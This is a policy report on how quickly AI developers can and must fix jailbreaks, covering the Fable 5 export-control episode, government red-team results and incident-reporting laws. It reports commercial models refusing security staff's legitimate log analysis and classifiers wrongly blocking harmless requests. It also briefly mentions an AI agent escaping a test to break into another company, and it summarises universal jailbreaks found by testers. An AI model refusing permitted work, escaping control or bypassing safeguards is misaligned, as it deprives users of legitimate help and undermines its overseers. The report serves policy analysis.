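It is harder to say when a jailbreak is fixed than when a software flaw is. Patching a server removes the flaw, but a classifier only makes a jailbreak less likely to work. If a classifier blocks a technique 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that still get past its safeguards aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, so the percentage alone may overstate the danger.

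Defenders can also benefit from the length of an attack. OpenAI expects that a serious cyberattack would take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model. A jailbreak that works on 90% of exchanges would work on 50 in a row only about 0.5% of the time. This is one reason OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work on a single task than about universal ones. But the attacker can retry a blocked step, so this protection depends on the developer noticing repeated attempts and suspending the account.

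A rule setting a deadline for fixing jailbreaks would therefore have to define what counts as a fix. It might require a developer to block the reported technique and a set of variants in, say, 99% of attempts. The choice of variants would matter as much as the percentage, because if the variants were easy to block, a developer could meet the requirement with a fix that attackers would soon get around.

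### The cost of blocking too much

Harmful requests are rare, so even a small rate of mistakes affects many legitimate users. Suppose a service gets 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones, or about 5,000. If tightening the classifier to catch another 50 harmful requests raises the error rate to 0.5%, it wrongly blocks about 50,000. These figures are invented except for the 0.05%, but they show why developers can't simply tighten the classifier after every report.

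The published rates are difficult to compare because one is per session and the other is per request. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5 handed requests to another model in under 5% of sessions, according to The Hacker News (2026). The January system's rate was 0.05% of requests. If each session had 50 requests and the classifier blocked one request in a thousand, about 5% of sessions would include a block. The 5% figure also includes sessions in which the classifier was right to block a request.

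When AI models refuse legitimate requests, much of the harm falls on security staff, because their work resembles an attacker's. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in by an AI agent that had escaped from a test at OpenAI. According to *Policy Pulse*, its staff first tried leading commercial models, all of which refused to analyse the attack logs. They finished the work with GLM 5.2, which they could run on their own machines. A strict deadline for fixing jailbreaks could make such refusals more common, since the quickest way to meet it is to block more requests of every kind.

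### Models that cannot be recalled

GLM 5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer has published the numerical values that make it work. Anyone with suitable computers can download it and run it without the developer's classifiers. If somebody finds a jailbreak, the developer can release a safer version but can't make anybody switch to it or delete the old one. A deadline for fixing open-weight models after release has even less effect than a patching deadline for ordinary software, because users of ordinary software usually want the patch, while people who want harmful answers have good reason to keep the old version.

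Regulators therefore have to assess an open-weight model before its release. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and its US counterpart CAISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before its weights were due to be released. Kimi K3 succeeded in none of 41 tasks that required exploiting real software, while leading models averaged 20. This suggests that its release would add little to what serious attackers could already do. Deciding whether to release a model as capable as the leading ones would be much harder, because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards.

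### The test of January 2026

The best result for classifiers so far comes from Anthropic's tests of its two-stage system. The company's first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but outsiders still found one universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested later versions by paying people to attack them.

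The testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it produced harmful answers to more than five of the questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | Share of real traffic refused |
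|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier reading both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| First two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding what the paper calls a universal jailbreak. This is a strong result, but it depends on a strict definition of "universal". Elsewhere the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on a majority of the questions in a field. The single high-risk jailbreak worked on at least six of the eight questions, so it would arguably qualify under that looser definition.

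The comparison between systems is also uncertain because there was only one such jailbreak. If the final system were no better than the previous generation, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about 15% of the time. The paid testers also may not have been the strongest attackers. The table gives the first two-stage system a zero, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks in it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

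### What government testers found

Results in cybersecurity have been much worse for defenders. In April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied, including requests in long tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't check whether the final repair worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

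Claude Fable 5 held up somewhat better in June. One outside company tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on it and got no harmful answers to single requests about cyberattacks. But UK AISI found a way past the safeguards for single questions within a few hours, and extended it to tasks with several steps after about two days. It failed to get the model to complete long attacks. SC Media quotes the institute as warning that its testing was brief and that how long the bypasses took doesn't measure how Fable 5 compares with other models.

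In July OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI had designed the model's safeguards to block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than its earlier ones. By launch OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate each reported jailbreak, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

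UK AISI had advantages that criminals lack. OpenAI gave it the exact wording of the policy the safeguards enforce and showed it in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. An outsider would probably need much longer than a few hours. But OpenAI had repaired the system between rounds, so the results are good evidence that fixing the reported jailbreaks does not remove the underlying weakness.

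Safeguards can improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for some kinds of request. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Attackers' methods are improving too. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, argues that a technique published in February 2026 made jailbreaks easier to find again, soon after Anthropic's January result.

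Developers reported further progress in September. In OpenAI's own tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports fewer wrongly blocked requests than Fable 5 had at launch, even though Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the new model is more capable. The company had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the highest level on its own scale, but this does not rule out less serious ones.

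### How fast developers can fix jailbreaks

Google doesn't accept jailbreak reports through its vulnerability programme because it says fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute this, arguing that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers.

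No developer appears to have published how long individual jailbreaks took to fix after being reported, but a few dates give rough limits. Anthropic announced its new Fable 5 classifier on 30 June, 18 days after the government's order. Four private organisations began testing GPT-5.6 on 3 June, and OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before the launch on 9 July. Each fix therefore took at most 36 days, and some may have taken hours. Both developers had unusually strong reasons to hurry, since they couldn't sell their models normally until the work was done. A developer might take longer to act on a report about a model already on sale.

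These cases support what Barton-Cooper and Gleave say about reported techniques. A developer can block one in weeks at most, well within the 90 days that software makers often get. The evidence that a developer can block a whole class of techniques is weaker. UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had repaired the earlier ones, though it had inside information that ordinary attackers lack. A better test would measure how often a repaired classifier stops variants that the developer didn't use to build it.

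Google's position is more persuasive when applied to the underlying weakness. As CNAS explains, a model learns the boundary between acceptable and harmful requests from examples, and no set of examples defines that boundary perfectly. Anthropic also accepts that some jailbreaks exploit a fundamental capability and "will take a long time to patch". But the difficulty of a fix is a poor reason to turn reports away. Software makers accept reports of flaws that take months to fix, because they can often offer a mitigation in the meantime. An AI developer that learns of a jailbreak can at least block the known technique and watch for people using it.

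Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish repair times for each model. Those figures would help settle the dispute if the body also reported how often a jailbreak returned in another form. Otherwise, a developer that blocked only the reported wording within a day would look better than one that spent three weeks on a lasting repair.

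## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic withdrew the model three days after releasing it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of such controls against a particular frontier model, one of the most capable available. Officials had no established procedure. They set a deadline by telephone, and it took another 18 days to settle what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted.

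### From release to return

Anthropic released two versions of one model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

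Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes two earlier disputes. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to rule out some military uses of its models. Anthropic had also added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that officials had approved to use an earlier Mythos model. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

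That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to get Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards were meant to block. Amazon reported the finding to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported.

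At about 1 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. Anthropic had not done so by 2:30 pm. At 5:21 pm it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 pm it had shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

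Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. Talks with the administration ended on Monday 15 June with the controls still in place, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (Wired, 2026). On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. The exemption included the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's, but did not extend to Fable 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Over 100 US companies and federal agencies got access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, presumably because the government could choose who used it.

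### Whether Anthropic refused to act

David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had been the White House's AI czar, gave the administration's account the next day. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, which made the "operability of a cyber weapon" possible. Sacks said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. A White House official told Politico that the NSA had seen Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof" (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). Politico also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model. CNAS also writes that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic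 did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

A source close to Anthropic disputed this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). The source said that officials gave no details in the first call and only demanded that Anthropic take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow potential jailbreak. The company said it would obey, but argued that applying the same standard to every developer "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set by law.

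In both accounts, Anthropic treated the flaw as minor and left the model online that afternoon. The accounts differ on whether it refused to repair the flaw, and the evidence on that point comes mostly from unnamed people with a reason to blame the other side. Amazon had already told Anthropic what it had found, which weakens Anthropic's complaint about missing details, but Anthropic could only infer that officials meant the same jailbreak. Anthropic also had no realistic way to build and test a better classifier in 90 minutes, so if officials did offer a choice between fixing the model and withdrawing it, only withdrawal was possible.

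The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Semafor) reported that officials also suspected someone in China had gained access to Mythos. That would help explain why the order was aimed at foreigners and why it covered Mythos 5, which the public couldn't use. If so, repairing Fable 5's safeguards addressed only some of the government's concerns.

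### What the Amazon report showed

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code they had planted flaws in. They got results with the kind of requests defenders make every day. She therefore denies that this was a jailbreak and warns that any fix would make the model worse at defensive work.

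Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. The letter shows how much the profession valued the models, but it isn't independent evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris believed no other outside expert had read the paper.

Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. It says every model it tried could also write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

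This is good evidence that the answers in the Amazon paper gave attackers almost nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. Less capable models could do these tasks because the tasks were easy, so their success doesn't show what the technique would have achieved on a hard target, where Fable 5's underlying model is much better than the others. Anthropic says the technique got only as far as the safety margin. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* reports that officials still believed after the talks that users could get past enough of the guardrails to reach Mythos's abilities. A test on difficult, previously unknown flaws would have largely settled the disagreement, but neither side's public account describes one.

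### The repair and Anthropic's promises

Anthropic's new classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more coding requests. Moussouris was therefore wrong that nobody could fix the behaviour, but right that a fix would hinder defenders. Moussouris was still complaining of "trigger-happy guardrails" after the model returned.

Testers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards from before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when it issued the order. They may still have considered the Amazon finding a risk, since safeguards can be strong overall and have a gap.

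Anthropic made several promises when the controls ended.

| Promise | Timing |
|---|---|
| Give government testers access to major new models and their safeguards | Before broad release |
| Investigate significant jailbreaks and notify the government | "Quickly" |
| Start deploying temporary protections against the most severe jailbreaks | "Immediately" after confirming the severity |
| Monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports | Round the clock |
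| Let the government test new safeguards built in response to jailbreaks | None given |

Anthropic also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry. None of these promises sets a number of days for fixing a jailbreak. "Immediately" comes closest, but it refers to starting work rather than finishing it, and Anthropic has no time limit for confirming how severe a jailbreak is. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. For less severe jailbreaks, it promises to investigate and tell the government quickly, but sets no deadline for the fix.

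Lutnick's letter lifting the controls listed three broader commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no right to a hearing or an appeal, and that the detailed terms remain undisclosed.

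### A 90-minute deadline

Anthropic's deadline was 90 minutes, whereas CISA's shortest standard deadline for federal agencies is three days. The jailbreak also did not meet CISA's conditions for listing a flaw, because no published account mentions an attack that used it and no fix existed when officials called.

The government never said in advance what would count as a fix. Lutnick's letter of 12 June didn't mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo. Herrera and Nolan write that in the following days officials reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Officials eventually accepted a classifier that stops one technique almost every time, together with the promises about future models. That is a sensible standard for a single repair, but Anthropic could not have known on 12 June that it would have to meet it.

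The order also didn't require a fix. Read literally, it would have let Anthropic keep selling an unrepaired Fable 5 to Americans if it could verify their nationality, so an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak. A foreign hospital's security team would have needed a licence even for a repaired model. The order dealt with the jailbreak only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American.

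Anthropic shut the models off less than five hours after the letter arrived, much faster than organisations can disconnect every copy of a vulnerable program. The repair and negotiations together took 18 days, but Anthropic's timeline doesn't include the date the new classifier was ready, so the time needed for the repair alone is unknown. An order written for such cases could have required Anthropic to widen the safety margin within hours, then allowed a few weeks for a more precise classifier. CAISI would still have checked the result, so Anthropic wouldn't have been certifying its own work.

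### Whether access to a model is an export

Mayer Brown explains that Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's export regulations also let it inform a company that a licence is required if there is an unacceptable risk that certain countries, including China and Russia, will put an item to military-intelligence use. The department regularly sends such "is informed" letters about semiconductors, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*, but it had never restricted access to a model this way.

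The main dispute was whether using a model over the internet is an export. A Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the rules already covered it.

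The government could have replied that access might let a foreign company copy the technology by sending the model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner that version as a release of the source code.

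Rozenshtein also raised the possibility that some of Fable 5's answers might themselves be controlled technology, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items. That could apply to instructions for a cyberattack, but the order also stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 for tasks such as translating a letter. The order had a stronger legal basis for keeping Anthropic's foreign employees away from the weights, though Rozenshtein notes that some of those employees may have been the researchers needed to fix the problem.

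The worldwide scope was hard to justify too. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order applied to foreign nationals from every country, including allies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds. On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible". After the letter was published, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground".

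No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it cancelled. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so its criticism of the order comes from one side of the dispute. The government can still use the same legal theory again, and any short ban may end before a judge can rule on it.

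### What the outage cost

Fable 5 was offline for nearly 19 days. Legion claimed that every day without it disrupted the company's product and operations (Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*). But the model had been public for only about three days, so few customers can have depended on it, and they could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. Even so, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every internal tool that might call the withdrawn models, including tools that adopt the newest model automatically. Spencer Fane notes that many contracts didn't cover an outage of this length, which was too long for the usual service credits but perhaps too short to justify ending the contract.

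Defenders lost more, because Mythos 5 was meant to help them find flaws before attackers did. The approved American organisations went without it for two weeks, and those abroad waited longer because the 26 June exemption covered only US organisations. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

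The order may also discourage companies from disclosing vulnerabilities. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI developers might keep more models to themselves and talk less to the government about possible vulnerabilities (Ma (2026), in *It's not a jailbreak*). Amazon had followed the usual practice of privately telling the developer first, but the developer had to withdraw its model within days of the report. A finder who wants to avoid that may keep quiet next time, or tell only the developer. Supporters of the order could answer that it gives developers a strong reason to take such reports seriously. Whether it has had either effect is unknown.

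### The gentler treatment of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to Stratfor, OpenAI said it was doing this at the government's request and didn't believe such a process should become the long-term default. The White House approved a wider release on 8 July, and the public got the model the next day.

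| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Export control order backed by penalties | Request to the company |
| Stage | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| Length of the restriction | 18 days | 12 days |
| Finding most discussed | Narrow bypass reported by Amazon | Universal jailbreaks found by UK AISI |

*Policy Pulse* argued that the GPT-5.6 finding was worse because those jailbreaks were universal and worked on long tasks. On the published evidence that is right, although Fable 5's safeguards had not completely stopped UK AISI either. The government still had some grounds for treating the companies differently. OpenAI had not yet released its model to the public, so it could fix the reported jailbreaks without taking anything away from users. It had also agreed to the government's request, whereas Anthropic had not taken Fable 5 down when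 officials asked.

The government's stated reason for singling out Anthropic is less consistent with what happened next. An administration official told Axios on 13 June that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Either that model had reached the bar, or the government was using some other test. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models.

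President Trump's executive order of 2 June had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) nonetheless describes the two cases together as an involuntary licensing system in practice. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it defines a dangerous jailbreak or gives a developer longer than 90 minutes to deal with one.

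## Laws that already set clocks for AI developers

Officials improvised the export control order against Fable 5, but lawmakers in California, New York and the EU had already set legal deadlines for AI developers. Most of these are deadlines for reporting, and they start only after serious harm or something close to it. Fewer rules require a developer to correct a model, and most of those don't specify how many days the developer has.

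### California's 15 days

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, an amount only the largest models need. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, gives these developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

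The statute counts the 15 days from the discovery of an incident, so a developer that learns in June of an incident in March still has 15 days. A legislative analysis from the California State Assembly instead counts them from the incident itself.

The Act, which is also in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

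- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

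A jailbreak that has caused no harm is not any of these incidents. One requires the model to deceive its own developer, and all the others require actual harm.

Even a jailbreak that does great damage may not have to be reported. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few specified things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal uses a jailbroken model as an adviser during a ransomware attack that costs $2 billion. The developer could argue that it doesn't have to report the attack because the criminal is directing it.

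The 24-hour limit has a similar gap, because it applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. If a developer learns that somebody is using a jailbreak to plan an attack, the Act generally doesn't require the developer to warn anyone.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary with anonymised figures, which should show officially for the first time how often the deadline applies.

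### New York's 72 hours

New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*.

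Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, wrote that the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The deadline may be less strict than it looks, because under that wording a developer could investigate for three weeks before reaching a conclusion and still be on time.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered some jailbreaks that hadn't yet caused harm. Its list of safety incidents included a critical failure of a model's technical controls and unauthorised use of a model, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for building weapons could well have met that test before anybody used it. Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments brought it into line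 with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law also took on California's narrower definition of an incident. Hochul had a point about specificity, since developers find jailbreaks constantly and the bill didn't explain how much extra risk would make one reportable. But the narrower definition also removed the state's best chance of learning about a dangerous jailbreak early.

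The amended Act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules. The department could use that power to clarify when the 72 hours begin, though it would have to work within the Act's definition of an incident. The state attorney general can enforce the Act, but private citizens can't sue under it, according to IRMI.

### Europe's two to 15 days

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted to help companies comply, gives a different deadline for each kind of harm, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

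| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Act sets no number of days for general-purpose models, although BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes these timelines as specified in the Act. Whether they are in the Act or the code matters because companies don't have to follow the code. They may show compliance with the Act in other ways, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The duty to report has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

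The company has to report if it reasonably suspects, even without proof, that its model caused the harm, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). One death is enough, whether or not a human was directing the model. The criminal's $2 billion ransomware attack would therefore probably start a deadline in Europe if it hit a hospital or a power company, even if it didn't start one in California.

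A jailbreak that has caused no harm still wouldn't start a clock. A researcher who gets a model to write an exploit in a test has not disrupted any infrastructure, and the cybersecurity category is meant for real breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights. Signatories also have to keep their risk assessments up to date, so a serious jailbreak might lead them to revise theirs.

The first report must cover the cause of the incident and any corrective action. The company must then send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A company that took six months to make the repair would have to send about six updates, but it would not miss a deadline.

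### The EU's power to order a correction

Article 79 of the AI Act limits how long a company can take to act on an AI system that breaks the Act. The authority that enforces product rules in an EU country can examine a system it suspects of endangering people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds the system breaks the Act, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The authority chooses the deadline, but according to the text on ai-act-law.eu, this can be no more than 15 working days, or less if another EU product law sets a shorter limit.

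An order issued on Monday 7 September 2026, for example, would have had a deadline no later than Monday 28 September. That is three weeks, the same as CISA's usual deadline for KEV flaws before June 2026. But the EU deadline starts only after the authority finishes its evaluation, which has no time limit. If the company doesn't act, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 79*.

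The authority can use this power against few jailbreaks because it first has to find that the system breaks a rule in the Act. High-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, must be resilient against attempts to manipulate their output. A system could breach that requirement if a jailbreak let applicants rewrite their own scores. A general chatbot has no such duty under the rules for AI systems, so the authority may have no rule to enforce if a jailbreak makes the chatbot write ransomware. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the requirements for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Until those requirements apply, authorities can't base an order on a breach of them.

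The European Commission's *Article 82* covers high-risk systems that comply with every rule but are still dangerous. It lets the authority set any deadline for removing the risk and doesn't include the 15-day maximum.

The Commission has a separate power over the models themselves under Article 93. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to mitigate the risk, or to restrict or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. A universal jailbreak for cyberattacks could meet that standard even if no one had been hurt. This power is probably the strongest that these laws give a regulator against a dangerous jailbreak. Article 93 sets no deadline, so the Commission would have to choose one for each case.

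### China and Italy in 2023

China came close to setting a general deadline for repairing models. On 11 April 2023 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for generative AI. Providers would have had to filter any rule-breaking output that they found or users reported, and then, within three months, train the model not to produce it again.

The final rules came out on 13 July 2023 and took effect that August. They kept the duty to repair the model but dropped the three-month deadline. A provider that discovers unlawful content must stop it promptly, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and, under a new requirement, report to the authorities.

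The draft sensibly separated the quick measure, filtering, from the slow one, retraining, and developers repair jailbreaks in much the same way today. But it also required providers to guarantee that a model would never repeat a kind of output. No developer can do that, so every provider would eventually have broken the rule. The word "promptly" avoids that problem but leaves the regulator to decide afterwards whether a provider took too long.

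The final Chinese rules still reach further in one respect than the American or European ones, because unlawful output can trigger the duty to correct even if it has harmed nobody. A jailbreak that produces such output in a public service can therefore trigger that duty.

Italy's data protection authority set deadlines for a single product, ChatGPT, in spring 2023. It blocked the service at the end of March over privacy concerns. In April it gave OpenAI until the 30th to meet a list of conditions, including a clearer privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and an age check. It allowed until 30 September for a stronger age verification system. OpenAI made changes and restored the service on 28 April. Officials could check most of these conditions by looking at the website, but that wouldn't be enough to check a safeguard that works only some of the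 time.

### Orders to repair Grok

By late December 2025, many users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes. Such images had begun to appear in May, and Grok posted them publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated more than three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show minors (Dias, 2026, *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes*).

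Users could get many of these images with a plain request, without a jailbreak. The case is still useful because several regulators demanded that a company repair an AI system's safeguards, and outsiders tested the repair.

| Authority | Date in 2026 | Demand | Time given |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's IT ministry | 2 January | Stop the unlawful images | At once |
| India's IT ministry | 2 January | Report on the action taken | 72 hours |
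| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | 5 January | Explain how X was protecting users | 4 days |
| Three Brazilian authorities | 20 January | Stop Grok making the images | At once |
| Three Brazilian authorities | 20 January | Confirm this and supply a timetable for the rest | 7 days |
| Three Brazilian authorities | 20 January | Set up procedures to find and remove existing images | 30 days |
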